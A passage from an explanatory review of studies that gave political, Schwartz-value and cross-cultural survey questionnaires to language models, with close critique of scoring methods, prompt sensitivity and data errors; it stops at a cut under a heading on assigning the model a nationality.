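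### Other teams and other tests

Other researchers soon repeated the Political Compass result. TU Dortmund University's *ChatGPT Shows Tendencies Towards Progressive Political Views* summarises a study by Jérôme Rutinowski and colleagues, first released in 2023. ChatGPT landed in the left-libertarian quadrant in every run. The team also gave it questionnaires from the website iSideWith on the politics of each G7 country, and its answers leaned progressive overall across 70 runs.

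Members of the same group later ran the Political Compass Test 100 times on each of two models that OpenAI had released in March 2023 (Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues, 2024, *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?*). GPT-3.5 averaged −6.59 on the economic axis and −6.07 on the social axis. GPT-4 was closer to the centre, at −5.40 and −4.73, and its scores varied less between runs.

GPT-4's more moderate score may reflect its avoidance of strong answers rather than more moderate opinions. Across all the runs, including some where the models played assigned political roles, GPT-3.5 chose a "strongly" option 31% of the time and GPT-4 only 3%. Strong answers usually count for more, so a model that avoids them will tend to score closer to the centre even if it takes the same side as another model on every statement.

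GPT-4 was also better than GPT-3.5 at playing a political role. It landed in the intended quadrant for all four roles that Weber and colleagues assigned, while GPT-3.5's averages fell in the wrong quadrant for two. GPT-3.5 still scored as libertarian when told to play an authoritarian leftist, and it scored as authoritarian when told to play a libertarian rightist. The paper's text lists the authoritarian right as a third failure, but the averages in its table are in the correct quadrant for that role.

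In *More human than human*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023) asked the model for its own answer to each Political Compass statement, then for the answers an average Democrat and an average Republican would give. They repeated this 100 times with the statements in random order. On 58 of the 62 statements, the model's own average answer was closer to the one it gave for a Democrat. They also asked it to answer as supporters of Lula and Bolsonaro in Brazil and of Labour and the Conservatives in Britain, and concluded that it leaned towards the left-wing side in all three countries.

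The paper's title refers to ChatGPT, and the University of East Anglia described the model as "version 3.5", but the researchers used text-davinci-003, an earlier model from the same GPT-3.5 series. They also put all the statements into a single prompt, so the model wrote most of its own answers after a series of partisan ones, which may have influenced them.

The prompt also told the model to choose an option without explaining its choice. In 2023, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by hand and published the results in a blog post, "Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?". Röttger and colleagues report that these results match their finding that models often choose no option unless the prompt forces them to.

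The comparison also assumes that the model can accurately portray Democrats and Republicans. On a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree), the model averaged 1.50 when answering as a Democrat and 1.06 as a Republican on the statement that the rich are too highly taxed. On a scale from 0 to 10, the order reversed, and the Democrat averaged 5.83 and the Republican 7.27. On "the freer the market, the freer the people", the Republican agreed more on the short scale and the Democrat agreed more on the long one. If changing the answer scale can swap the two parties' positions, the model's closeness to one of them is weak evidence of partisanship.

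The broadest survey of chatbots, Rozado's *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), gave 11 political tests to 24 conversational models in December 2023 and January 2024, including versions of GPT-4, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Llama 2 and Mistral. Each model took each test ten times. On the Political Compass Test the models averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social axis, with standard deviations of 1.74 and 1.63.

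Most of the other tests also placed the models left of centre. On the iSideWith quiz for the United States, their answers matched the positions of the Democrats and Greens more closely than those of the Republicans and the Libertarian Party. On the British version, they were closer to Labour, the Liberal Democrats and Sinn Féin than to the Conservatives and the Democratic Unionists. Only the Nolan Test classified most models as centrist. Rozado could not explain this result and called for more work on whether such tests are valid.

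The evidence that chatbots lean left is stronger than the evidence that they lean libertarian. On the Political Spectrum Quiz, the models were clearly left of centre, but their average on the authoritarian-libertarian axis did not differ significantly from zero. The Political Coordinates Test, however, showed a libertarian lean.

Rozado's statistical tests treat the 24 models as independent, but some share a base model. Some developers may also have trained their models on text written by ChatGPT, which could have passed on ChatGPT's political lean. Rozado considered this but doubted that it could explain the result for every model.

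### Could a habit of disagreeing explain the result?

The Political Compass Test has a flaw that could create a libertarian score by accident. Motoki and colleagues scored the answers with a table of weights. For "The rich are too highly taxed", for example, strong disagreement counts −7 on the economic axis, disagreement −5, agreement 0 and strong agreement +1. They added up the weights for each axis and converted the two sums into coordinates:

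economic score = sum of economic weights ÷ 8 + 0.38

social score = sum of social weights ÷ 19.5 + 2.41

The economic statements are evenly balanced. Disagreement counts as left-wing on nine of them and as right-wing on the other nine. The social statements are not. Disagreement counts as libertarian on 31 of the 43 and as authoritarian on only 12. A respondent who gives the same answer to every statement therefore gets these scores:

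| Answer to every statement | Economic score | Social score |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Agree | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Disagree | −0.2 | −2.4 |
| Strongly disagree | 0.0 | −4.4 |

A model that disagrees with every statement would look moderately or strongly libertarian without holding any consistent view. This habit could produce the average social score of −4.19 in Rozado's study, but not the average economic score of −3.69, because giving the same answer to every question leaves the economic score near zero.

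The answers to individual statements show that text-davinci-003 was responding to their content. Its average answer was to agree with all 12 social statements where agreement is libertarian, and to disagree with 27 of the other 31. On the economic axis, it took the left-wing side on 16 of the 18 statements. This check covers only one model under one prompt, but that model is closely related to the first ChatGPT.

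### Older models in all four quadrants

Earlier language models did not share the chatbots' lean. Feng, Park and colleagues gave the Political Compass Test to 14 language models and some of their variants in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023). The models included ChatGPT and GPT-4, but most of the others were older or smaller, such as BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Their results fell in all four quadrants.

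The researchers had the BERT-type models fill in the missing word in "I ___ with this statement". They compared the total probability of words such as "agree" and "support" with that of words such as "disagree" and "oppose". For models that generate text, they classified the stance of free responses.

BERT and related models were generally more authoritarian than the GPT models. Feng and colleagues suggested that this difference reflects the models' training data. Much of the early models' training text came from books, while newer models were trained mainly on web pages, which tend to be more liberal. They added that training on human feedback could also have contributed.

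To test the effect of training data directly, the researchers trained RoBERTa and GPT-2 further on six collections of text from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news outlets and Reddit forums. Left-leaning text generally moved the models towards the liberal left, and right-leaning text towards the conservative right. The largest change they highlighted was in RoBERTa's social score, which went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit forums.

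Most of the other changes were small. Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average, and news text moved it by 0.64. More text and longer training did not push the model to the extremes of the scale.

The imbalance in the test may explain some of these results. RoBERTa's score of 2.97 is between the scores for agreeing and strongly agreeing with everything, and −3.03 is between those for disagreeing and strongly disagreeing with everything. A model that switched from agreeing with everything to disagreeing with everything would therefore move by about the same amount. The models' social scores were also 2.97 points from zero on average, compared with 0.87 for their economic scores, and constant answers would produce a similar gap. Feng and colleagues instead suggested that the gap arose because people discuss social issues more than economic ones online, but their averages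 can't show which explanation is right.

Training on partisan text also changed RoBERTa's performance on other tasks, which a tendency to agree with questionnaire statements would not explain. Feng and colleagues trained the original model and four partisan versions to detect hate speech and misinformation. Overall performance on hate speech hardly changed. On one of the two datasets, balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across the categories) was 88.7% for the original model and 88.3% for the version trained on right-leaning Reddit forums. On misinformation, the original model scored 88.8% and the right-leaning Reddit version scored 86.0%.

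The differences were clearer for particular targets. At detecting hate speech against Black people, the version trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit forums scored 88.0. For hate speech against white people, the right-leaning Reddit version scored 86.9 and the left-leaning Reddit version 85.1. The pattern did not hold for every target, since the right-leaning Reddit version was the worst of the four at detecting hate speech against men.

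When detecting misinformation, the left-leaning versions were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with left-leaning ones such as CNN and the *New York Times*. The right-leaning versions did the opposite. Combining the partisan versions worked better than using any one of them and raised balanced accuracy on misinformation to 90.9%. Most of these differences are a few points, but a content filter makes so many decisions that they could still affect many people.

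Rozado showed that further training can also shift a chatbot's political lean. He trained one version of GPT-3.5 on left-leaning magazines and books and another on right-leaning ones, and gave each version artificial answers to political questions, written from the matching side. About seven million tokens per version were enough to shift the two models in the intended directions, so a chatbot need not lean left-libertarian. The base models he tested scored near the centre but often answered incoherently, so those tests could not show whether the usual lean comes from the original training text or from post-training.

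### What rewording and free text changed

The most serious objection to all these results concerns the method. Röttger and colleagues argued that a test is unreliable if small changes in the prompt alter its result. To check for this, they kept the multiple-choice format and changed only the opening question.

They wrote ten equivalent versions of that question and gave them to GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, the two models that complied most often. The table shows two of the wordings for each model.

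| Model | Wording | Economic score | Social score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | how it "perceives" the statement | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | "state your opinion" | −3.2 | −4.4 |
| Mistral 7B | its "perspective" on the statement | −3.6 | −5.2 |
| Mistral 7B | how it "perceives" the statement | −6.0 | −3.5 |

Each model's two most distant results were farther apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own map of the 2020 US election. GPT-3.5 both agreed and disagreed with 23 of the 62 statements, depending on the wording, and Mistral did so with 14.

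The same study also prompted the models to write free text about each statement, such as a blog post or an opinion piece, that took a clear stance. GPT-4 then classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and its labels matched human labels in 99% to 100% of a sample.

On 19 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in free text, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement. Röttger and colleagues concluded that the models gave more right-leaning and more libertarian answers in free text.

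The evidence for the rightward part of that conclusion is weak. The reported percentages mean that 4 of GPT-3.5's 6 changed answers on economic statements moved right, as did 7 of Mistral's 10. Every change was from agreement to disagreement, and disagreement is right-wing on half of the economic statements, so about half of the changes would be rightward by chance. The counts are too small to show a real ideological shift. The libertarian change is easier to explain, because disagreement counts as libertarian on most of the social statements.

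The earlier robustness checks answer only part of the objection, because they support the direction of the lean but provide little evidence of its size. Hartmann and colleagues found the same quadrant with all five variants of the Political Compass Test, but they ran each variant only once. Röttger and colleagues noted that ChatGPT appeared much closer to the centre when the statements were negated.

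Rozado replied that the "spinning arrow" kept pointing in a similar direction across models, tests and repeated runs. He used many different phrases to introduce the statements and to ask for an answer, yet the median variation in a model's score between runs was only about 8% of its average. But he chose new phrases at random for each statement, so their effects largely cancelled out within each run. Röttger and colleagues used one wording for a whole test, so its effect could build up across the statements. Rozado's method gives a more stable average, but it doesn't show that a single wording would give the same score.

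The two sets of results are compatible. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under every wording in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, so the claim that these chatbots tended to give left-libertarian answers is well supported. A claim that one model is two points further left than another is well supported only if the researchers gave both models the same prompts and tried several wordings. Even then, the result may not predict a model's position on a particular issue in an essay.

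Agreement between tests does not solve the problem of forced choice. Rozado repeated a question up to ten times when a model gave no valid answer. About 33% of GPT-4's responses were invalid, mostly because it said it had no political preferences. A user who asks the same question once may therefore get no opinion.

### Later models and open-ended measures

Newer studies rely less on multiple-choice tests. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) combined four methods to compare 20 conversational models. Three of the methods used text that the models wrote in response to open-ended requests.

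The first method compared the models' vocabulary with speeches in the US Congress. Rozado selected 1,000 two-word phrases typical of Democrats, such as "gun violence", and 1,000 typical of Republicans, such as "balanced budget". He then had the models write policy proposals and comments on public figures, and measured which party's phrases they used more. All the conversational models used language closer to the Democrats'. When he applied the same measure to a million news articles from 48 outlets, the results had a correlation of 0.80 with independent ratings of the outlets' bias.

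This check makes the measure credible for news, but the result on chatbots may have arisen because Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" are more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "fiscal year". Rozado raised this possibility and could not rule it out.

For the second method, GPT-4o-mini classified the models' policy proposals as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. It found mostly left-leaning views in the proposals of every conversational model. For the third method, GPT-4o-mini rated how positively the models wrote about 290 politicians, judges and journalists. The models tended to be more positive about those on the left. GPT-4o-mini is itself a chatbot, so its own lean, if it has one, could affect where it draws the line between left and centre. More positive text about one group can also reflect differences in what its members have done.

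The fourth method used three political tests, including the Political Compass Test, and again placed the conversational models left of centre on average. In the combined ranking, Google's small Gemma 1.1 2B was the least biased, followed by xAI's Grok. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash were the most biased, and OpenAI's GPT-4o was the fourth most biased. Rozado warned that a different mix of methods could change the ranking.

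The agreement between four quite different methods is stronger evidence than another multiple-choice test would be. But the newest models in the study, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, and their developers have released several generations since. The results don't show whether, or how far, today's chatbots lean.

A model's political scores also depend on the role it plays. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave the Political Compass Test to seven open-weight models, each playing 200,000 invented characters described by things like their jobs and interests. Even without political labels in the descriptions, the scores of the largest models covered up to 49% of the test's map, compared with 14% to 35% for the smallest.

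They then added political labels to the characters. A right-authoritarian label moved every model in the intended direction. A left-libertarian label usually had a smaller effect, and it moved three of the four smallest models rightward on the economic axis. The difference may be because models that already lean towards the libertarian left have less room to move further in that direction. All the prompts were in English and the test reflects Western politics, so the results may differ in other languages or political settings.

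A chatbot that adapts to what it knows about a user could therefore give different political answers to different people, although Bernardelle and colleagues did not test whether this affects anyone's opinions. They also cite IssueBench, a 2026 benchmark by Röttger and colleagues that measures bias in how models respond to realistic requests for writing help. The results showed persistent biases that vary by issue, which a single point on a political map can't show.

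## Which of Schwartz's basic values did models rate highest?

Language models that took Schwartz's value questionnaires usually rated universalism (concern for all people and for nature) among the highest. Self-direction (thinking and acting independently) and benevolence (caring for people close to you) often came near the top too, while power usually scored low. But the ranking could change a lot when researchers altered the prompt, and one early comparison with people used mislabelled human data.

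### The circle of values

Schwartz arranged the ten values in a circle, according to whether a person can easily pursue them together. Nine of them form four groups.

| Group | Values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism, benevolence | Self-enhancement |
| Self-enhancement | Power (control over people and resources), achievement (personal success) | Self-transcendence |
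| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation (excitement and novelty) | Conservation |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |

The tenth value, hedonism, lies between openness to change and self-enhancement.

Schwartz's circle places compatible values next to each other and conflicting values opposite each other. Power is next to achievement because the same actions can often bring a person both dominance and success. It is opposite universalism because few actions both dominate people and protect everyone's welfare.

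Schwartz's theory predicts which ratings will rise and fall together. The European Social Survey measures values with a 21-item questionnaire called the Human Values Scale, which is documented by GESIS, a German social science institute. In the German data, the correlation was 0.98 between achievement and power, 0.83 between benevolence and universalism, and −0.20 between power and universalism.

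Every item on this scale describes someone who holds a value, so there are no reverse-scored items to cancel out a habit of agreeing. A respondent who answers "like me" to everything will score high on all ten values, including opposites. Researchers correct for this by centring the scores:

centred score = score for the value − the respondent's own average rating

A positive result means the value matters more to the respondent than the others do on average. The GESIS documentation recommends centring whenever researchers compare priorities, because the relative importance of competing values underlies people's attitudes and behaviour.

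### GPT-3 with and without its earlier answers

GPT-3's personality scores were close to the human average, but its value scores were much higher than people's. Miotto and colleagues gave it the Human Values Scale, with "they" in place of "he" or "she". One item measuring power describes people who want "a lot of money and expensive things". The researchers first sent each item in a separate prompt, then repeated the test with what they called a response memory, so that each prompt also contained the earlier items and GPT-3's answers.

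The table shows average scores across all temperatures, on a scale from 1 to 6. The human figures come from 54,673 people in 29 mostly European countries in 2012. The last three columns show each score minus the average of the ten values, which is 5.45 for GPT-3 with separate prompts, 3.97 for GPT-3 with memory and 4.30 for people.

| Value | GPT-3, separate | GPT-3, memory | People | GPT-3, separate (centred) | GPT-3, memory (centred) | People (centred) |
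|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.95 | 5.30 | 4.96 | +0.50 | +1.33 | +0.66 |
| Universalism | 5.92 | 5.39 | 4.82 | +0.47 | +1.42 | +0.52 |
| Security | 5.87 | 2.69 | 4.79 | +0.42 | −1.28 | +0.49 |
| Self-direction | 5.84 | 5.42 | 4.63 | +0.39 | +1.45 | +0.33 |
| Achievement | 5.62 | 3.85 | 4.03 | +0.17 | −0.12 | −0.27 |
| Power | 5.34 | 2.92 | 3.54 | −0.11 | −1.05 | −0.76 |
| Hedonism | 5.17 | 4.01 | 4.02 | −0.28 | +0.04 | −0.28 |
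| Stimulation | 5.14 | 5.25 | 3.64 | −0.31 | +1.28 | −0.66 |
| Tradition | 5.12 | 2.74 | 4.37 | −0.33 | −1.23 | +0.07 |
| Conformity | 4.51 | 2.17 | 4.19 | −0.94 | −1.80 | −0.11 |

The human column differs from the one that Miotto and colleagues printed because they took their figures from a table in the GESIS documentation that attaches six of the ten averages to the wrong values. That table gives 3.54 for security and 4.03 for power. Based on the item averages in the same documentation, security should be about 4.79 (its two items average 4.77 and 4.82) and power should be 3.54 (3.10 and 3.98). The averages for self-direction, stimulation, hedonism and achievement are also mislabeled. The other four values and the overall average are correct.

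With separate prompts, GPT-3 rated almost every value as important. Nine of its ten scores were above 5, although the paper's text puts them all between 4 and 5. Its benevolence score was about a point higher than the human one, but benevolence stood out slightly less among GPT-3's values than among people's. After centring, which subtracts the average score across all values, GPT-3's benevolence score was 0.50 (5.95 − 5.45) and the human score was 0.66 (4.96 − 4.30).

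The high scores could come from a tendency to answer with the digit 1. On the answer scale, 1 meant "very much like me" and 6 meant "not like me at all", and the researchers reversed the numbers afterwards, so a model that favoured 1 would get the top score for every value. At a temperature of 0.1, GPT-3 got the maximum score on every run for six values, including both power and universalism. At temperature 0, it scored only 5.0 for power. Both settings should almost always return the model's most probable answer, so something besides temperature probably differed between these runs.

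Memory changed the ranking. Self-direction, universalism, benevolence and stimulation scored above 5, while power and all three conservation values scored below 3. Security fell from 5.87 to 2.69. Miotto and colleagues considered these answers more coherent because values in the same group now had similar scores. The averages fit the four groups fairly well, but the correlations between values across runs don't fit the circle. Self-direction and stimulation, which are neighbours on it, had a correlation of 0.70 in the German data but −0.23 in GPT-3's answers.

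With the labels corrected and the scores centred, memory made GPT-3's values less similar to people's, although Miotto and colleagues concluded that it made them more similar. GPT-3's ten values differed from the human ones by an average of 0.3 points when it answered each item in a separate prompt, and by 1.0 when it could build on its earlier answers. A respondent who rated all ten values equally would differ by about 0.4, so GPT-3 was only slightly more human-like than that respondent without memory and much less human-like with it.

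Even the corrected comparison is rough. The documentation warns against comparing countries' averages on this scale, because people with the same values may answer some items differently depending on where they live. A language model may differ from people even more in how it answers the items.

### Older models and gendered wording

Pellert and colleagues found no consistent ranking of the values across older models. They gave the 57-item revised Portrait Values Questionnaire to six English-language models, including DeBERTa, BART and DistilRoBERTa.

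Most of the six models scored low on most values, whereas GPT-3 tended to score high. Neither tendency reveals much about priorities. BART and a multilingual version of DeBERTa scored nearly the same on all ten values. DistilRoBERTa scored higher on hedonism, stimulation and, to some extent, benevolence than on the other values, and DeBERTa scored high on achievement.

The differences between a model's scores on the male and female versions of the questionnaire were mostly small. The largest was in DeBERTa's achievement score, which was noticeably higher when the items described a man.

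idw's *Study Shows that Language-Based AI Models Have Hidden Morals and Values*, a press release about this work, made a broader claim. It stated that achievement stood out when the items described a man, and security and tradition when they described a woman. The paper's discussion of its results supports something narrower: signs of gender bias in some of the models, with one clear example.

### ChatGPT and its rivals in 2023

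In *What does ChatGPT return about human values?* (2023), Fischer and colleagues analyzed what ChatGPT wrote about values instead of asking it for ratings. They gave it 17 prompts that each named a value, then counted the words in its replies that a dictionary links to each of the ten values. Some values had two or three prompts, such as one for personal and one for societal security.

For every prompt, words linked to the named value were the most frequent. Text about tradition, for example, contained 208 tradition words and 16 stimulation words. The margin was smallest for interpersonal conformity (avoiding upsetting others), with 79 conformity words and 67 universalism words.

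The remaining words only partly fitted Schwartz's circle of values. Text about achievement contained 53 stimulation words and 42 power words, but only 2 security words and no tradition words. Text about personal security contained 111 universalism words and only 5 tradition words, although security and tradition belong to the same group.

Self-direction words appeared about 61 times on average in responses to prompts about other values, compared with 7 times for tradition words. These counts depend on how many words the dictionary lists for each value and how common those words are in English, as well as on any preference ChatGPT might have for independence. The experiment is therefore better evidence that ChatGPT could write about a value on request than that it ranked one value above another.

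*Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*, by Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues (2024), is the most informative study of how 2023's chatbots ranked the values. In August 2023 the researchers gave the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude 2, ten times each at default settings. They then compared the results with data from 53,472 people in 49 nations.

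All four models prioritised universalism and self-direction. They gave less weight than people did to achievement, power and security. Their value profiles still differed enough for a statistical analysis to tell the models apart.

Hadar-Shoval and colleagues told each model that its creators had designed it to have "a certain personality style when interacting with people", and asked how well each item matched what the creators had wanted. This complicates the results, because a model could answer by predicting how a technology company would like its product to behave, and few companies would ask for a product that seeks power. The researchers got consistent answers with a slightly different version of the prompt, but they changed only the sentence structure and some words, so this doesn't show how the models would answer without the idea of an intended personality.

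Ye and colleagues summarise this and other studies differently in their 2025 review, reporting that models tend to favour universalism, benevolence, conformity and security, and to oppose power and achievement. The two accounts of security may be compatible, because people in the European data also rate security highly. A model can therefore rate security above most of its other values and still give it less weight than people do.

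### When the circle appears

Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle according to how their ratings vary together, which a ranking of a model's average answers doesn't show. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, tested both the ranking and the circle in GPT-4, Gemini Pro, two Llama 3.1 models and two Gemma 2 models. They put all 57 items of the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire into one conversation and repeated the test 300 times with each of five prompts.

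The basic prompt simply asked how much each description was "like you". The other four assigned a character in different ways:

- a name and title
- an age, gender, occupation and hobby
- a short portrait that the model had written itself
- a value, which the researchers called a "Value Anchor"

A Value Anchor told the model, for example, to answer as a person who is "obeying all rules and laws".

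To test the ranking, the researchers centred the scores for the 19 values in Schwartz's refined theory and compared their order with the usual human order. To test the circle, they calculated the correlation between every pair of values across the 300 runs, then used multidimensional scaling to turn the correlations into a flat map where strongly correlated values lie close together. In human data this map is roughly a circle. They rotated and shifted each model's map to match the human map as closely as possible and measured the remaining distance between the two.

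The basic prompt did not produce answers like those of a human population. The prompts with characters produced more human-like answers, and the Value Anchor prompt came closest on both tests. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 gave similar results.

The basic prompt's failure is unsurprising. Without an assigned character, the runs differ mainly through random sampling, which won't make stimulation rise when conformity falls. The Value Anchor prompt adds the needed variation by having the model answer as a rule-follower in one run and an adventurer in another. Each prompt named only one value, so the model had to infer how such a person would rate the other 18. Its success shows that the model's answers reflect which values go together in people, but not that the model has a human-like set of values when nobody assigns it one.

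Rozen and colleagues built on 2023 work by Kovač and colleagues, who found that the values ChatGPT expressed changed greatly with the context. A ranking of ChatGPT's values therefore applies only to the contexts the researchers tried.

### Surveys of newer models

Newer chatbots still tend to rate concern for others highest on Schwartz questionnaires. In *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, Segerer (2025) gave a 40-item version to Google's Gemini 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. The odds of a higher rating were about 3.5 times as great for self-transcendence items, which cover concern for others, as for openness items.

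DeepSeek rated power and achievement lower than the other two models did, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. Its odds of giving a higher rating were an estimated one-eighth of theirs, with a range from almost zero to about nine-tenths. Segerer linked the result to collectivist culture in China, but DeepSeek's explanations of its answers suggest another reason, because it wrote that, as an AI, it had no personal goals or ambitions. Gemini also wrote that it did not want to impress anyone, but it treated good performance as a kind of success and chose "a little like me". The two models' ratings may have differed more because of how they applied a question about personal ambition to a chatbot than because of what they valued.

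The largest recent survey, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), had different results. It put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. It used questions from the World Values Survey instead of a Schwartz questionnaire and converted the answers into scores on the ten values. It also scored about 95,000 human respondents this way and sorted them into five types.

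The larger commercial models were mostly closest to the rarest type, which made up about 10.5% of the human respondents. These people scored high on stimulation, power and self-direction. The high power score conflicts with the low ratings for power in the questionnaire studies. This may be a result of converting World Values Survey answers into scores for Schwartz's values, which the survey was not designed to measure. Newer models may also answer differently.

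Zhang and colleagues also measured how far the models' values were from those of different countries. Most models were farther from their nearest country than any two countries were from each other, and about 92% of that gap (in squared distance) came from differences in average scores. They concluded that the models had a narrow set of values unlike that of any human population.

The evidence that the models differ from national populations is stronger than the evidence that each model's values are narrow. Only 11 of 21 representative models varied less than the least varied national group. The comparison is also between one model's repeated answers and the answers of many different people, and one person's repeated answers would probably vary less than a country's too.

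*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that another large study, STONIC, measured the same ten values in two ways across 35 configurations of open-weight models. The models answered the 40-item questionnaire and completed descriptions of situations in free text. The median correlation between the two rankings for the same model was only 0.04, based on 14 comparisons. Even a stable ranking on a Schwartz questionnaire may therefore reveal little about which values appear in a model's other writing.

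## Whose culture do the models' survey answers resemble?

The chatbots of 2023 answered international surveys more like people in the United States, Australia and western Europe than like people in countries such as Jordan, Ethiopia or Pakistan. Three research teams found this using different questions and methods. Later work has mostly confirmed it for newer models but also shows that a model's exact position is very uncertain. Researchers still disagree about the cause.

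### Matching answers question by question

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended Santurkar and colleagues' work with United States opinion polls to many countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. The questions include whether men make better business executives than women and whether employers should favour citizens over immigrants when jobs are scarce. The researchers, who worked at Anthropic, tested a single chat model from the company.

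For each question they compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer options with the shares of people in a country who chose them. Their similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which they calculated in this way:

1. Average the model's distribution P and the country's distribution Q to get a halfway distribution M.
2. Measure how far P is from M by adding up p × log(p ÷ m) over all the options, and do the same for Q.
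3. Average the two results and take the square root.

One question asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans chose it. The midpoint between these is 21.3%. With all other answers counted as one option and logarithms to base 2, the model's distribution is 0.267 from the midpoint distribution and the Americans' is 0.145 from it. The average of these two distances is 0.206, and its square root is 0.454. Subtracting that from 1 gives a similarity of about 0.55. The table repeats the calculation for two other countries.

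| Respondent | Chose "a strong economy" | Similarity to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 1.35% | |
| United States | 41.2% | 0.55 |
| Turkey | 48.67% | 0.49 |
| Russia | 83.08% | 0.22 |

A country's overall score is its average similarity across the questions. By default, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

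"Most similar" is a relative claim. Of the three groups, the Americans were closest to the model on the democracy question, but their answers were divided, while the model assigned nearly all its probability to one answer. The score also ignores the order of the options, so "agree strongly" is as far from "agree" as from "disagree strongly". The Wasserstein distance, which Santurkar and colleagues used for the American polls, accounts for this order.

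Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, asked a similar question about an OpenAI model that they identify only as GPT. They sampled 1,000 answers to each World Values Survey question and compared the model's answers on 262 variables with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group including Canada, Great Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. They were farthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

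They then correlated GPT's answers with each nation's average answers. The more culturally distant a nation was from the United States, the less its answers resembled GPT's (r = −0.70 across 49 nations). Atari and colleagues concluded that GPT's psychology is "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic).

National wealth predicted the similarity at least as well. The similarity had a correlation of 0.85 with both income per person and the United Nations' Human Development Index, and 0.69 with the share of people who use the internet. Rich countries also tend to be culturally closer to the United States, so these figures can't show whether GPT's answers resembled American culture in particular or rich societies in general.

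Atari and colleagues also found that GPT differed from all the human populations in some ways. When they reduced the survey answers to a smaller number of dimensions, GPT was an outlier on the third and fourth. Even the population most similar to a model may therefore answer quite differently from it.

GPT also did two tasks that didn't ask for opinions. In one, it chose which two of three things go together, such as shampoo, hair and beard. People in Western countries more often pair hair with beard because they belong to the same category, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo because shampoo is used on hair. GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

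For the other task, GPT listed ways "an average person" might complete a sentence starting with "I am". Like people in Western societies, it mostly gave personal characteristics rather than family ties and social roles. Its description of an average person was therefore Western too, although most people in the world are not Western.

### Ten questions on a map

The Inglehart-Welzel map, named after the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, represents a country's culture as a single point. Its horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of diversity and support for gender equality. Its vertical axis runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family and authority, to secular ones.

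The position comes from ten survey measures:

- happiness
- trust in other people
- respect for authority
- willingness to sign a petition
- the importance of God
- whether homosexuality is justifiable
- whether abortion is justifiable
- national pride
- an index of post-materialism (whether people put goals such as free speech above order and stable prices)
- an index of personal autonomy

Researchers first standardise each answer, which means subtracting the average human answer and dividing by the standard deviation. A statistical method called principal component analysis then finds two weighted sums of the ten answers, PC1 and PC2, that capture as much of the variation between people as possible. The map's coordinates are rescaled versions of these sums:

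horizontal position = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

vertical position = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

Someone who gave the average answer to every question would be at (0.38, −0.01). The two sums capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers, so respondents at the same point can still disagree about a lot.

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), Tao, Viberg and colleagues placed five OpenAI models on this map alongside 107 countries and territories. The final version, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024, includes GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o releases from April and May 2024, so only the results for GPT-3, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 concern models from before 2024.

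The researchers told each model, "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question." They repeated the survey with nine variations of this prompt, such as "typical person" and "world citizen", and averaged the resulting positions. GPT-3 received only the original wording because OpenAI withdrew the model before the researchers could test the others.

All five models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. GPT-3.5-turbo was 0.24 units from Sweden, GPT-4 was 0.86 from Australia, GPT-4-turbo was 0.21 from the Netherlands, and GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland. Jordan was the farthest country from all four, at distances from 4.10 to 5.14.

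All five models leaned strongly towards self-expression, but their positions on the traditional-secular axis varied, with no trend over time. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were more secular, GPT-4-turbo was more traditional, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 were near the global average.

The prompt asked for the answers of an average human being, so an accurate model's answers should have fallen near the middle of the map. The results reflect a mistaken picture of the average person at least as much as any values of the model's own. That mistake doesn't explain the findings of Durmus and colleagues, who asked their model the survey questions as originally written.

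### Telling the model its nationality

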